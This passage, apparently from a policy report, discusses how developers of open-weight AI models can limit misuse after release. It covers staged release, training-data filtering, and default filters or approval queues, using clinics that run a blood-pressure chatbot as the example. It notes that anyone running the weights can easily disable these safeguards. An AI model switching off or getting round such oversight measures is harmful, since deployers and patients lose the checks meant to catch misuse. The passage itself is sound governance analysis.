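A website that hosts the weights can remove them, but that doesn't affect existing copies. Partnership on AI notes that such sites enforce their rules through user accounts, so they have more control over people who upload models than over people who download them. Enforcement is easier when a clinic rents an open-weight model from a hosting company instead of running its own copy, because the company can monitor the clinic's traffic and suspend its access.

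A developer therefore has to make most of its repairs before it releases the weights. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, and then more people got access, including through an API. Z.AI published the weights only after it finished its safety evaluations. A developer could use the API stage to measure how many clinics review their drafts. If only 55% did so while the developer could still suspend them, the developer would have no reason to expect more after releasing the weights.

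Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, which Tse and colleagues consider one of the most durable defences. This may keep a model from learning about weapons, but a blood-pressure chatbot needs to know about drugs and doses, so its developers can't remove that material.

For honest deployers, the developer can package a filter or an approval queue with the weights and switch it on by default. Anyone who runs the model can easily disable these tools, but Tse and colleagues think add-on filters still help prevent accidental misuse. A busy clinic may well leave them on. The developer still couldn't count them in its safety argument without evidence from the clinics, because it would receive no logs.
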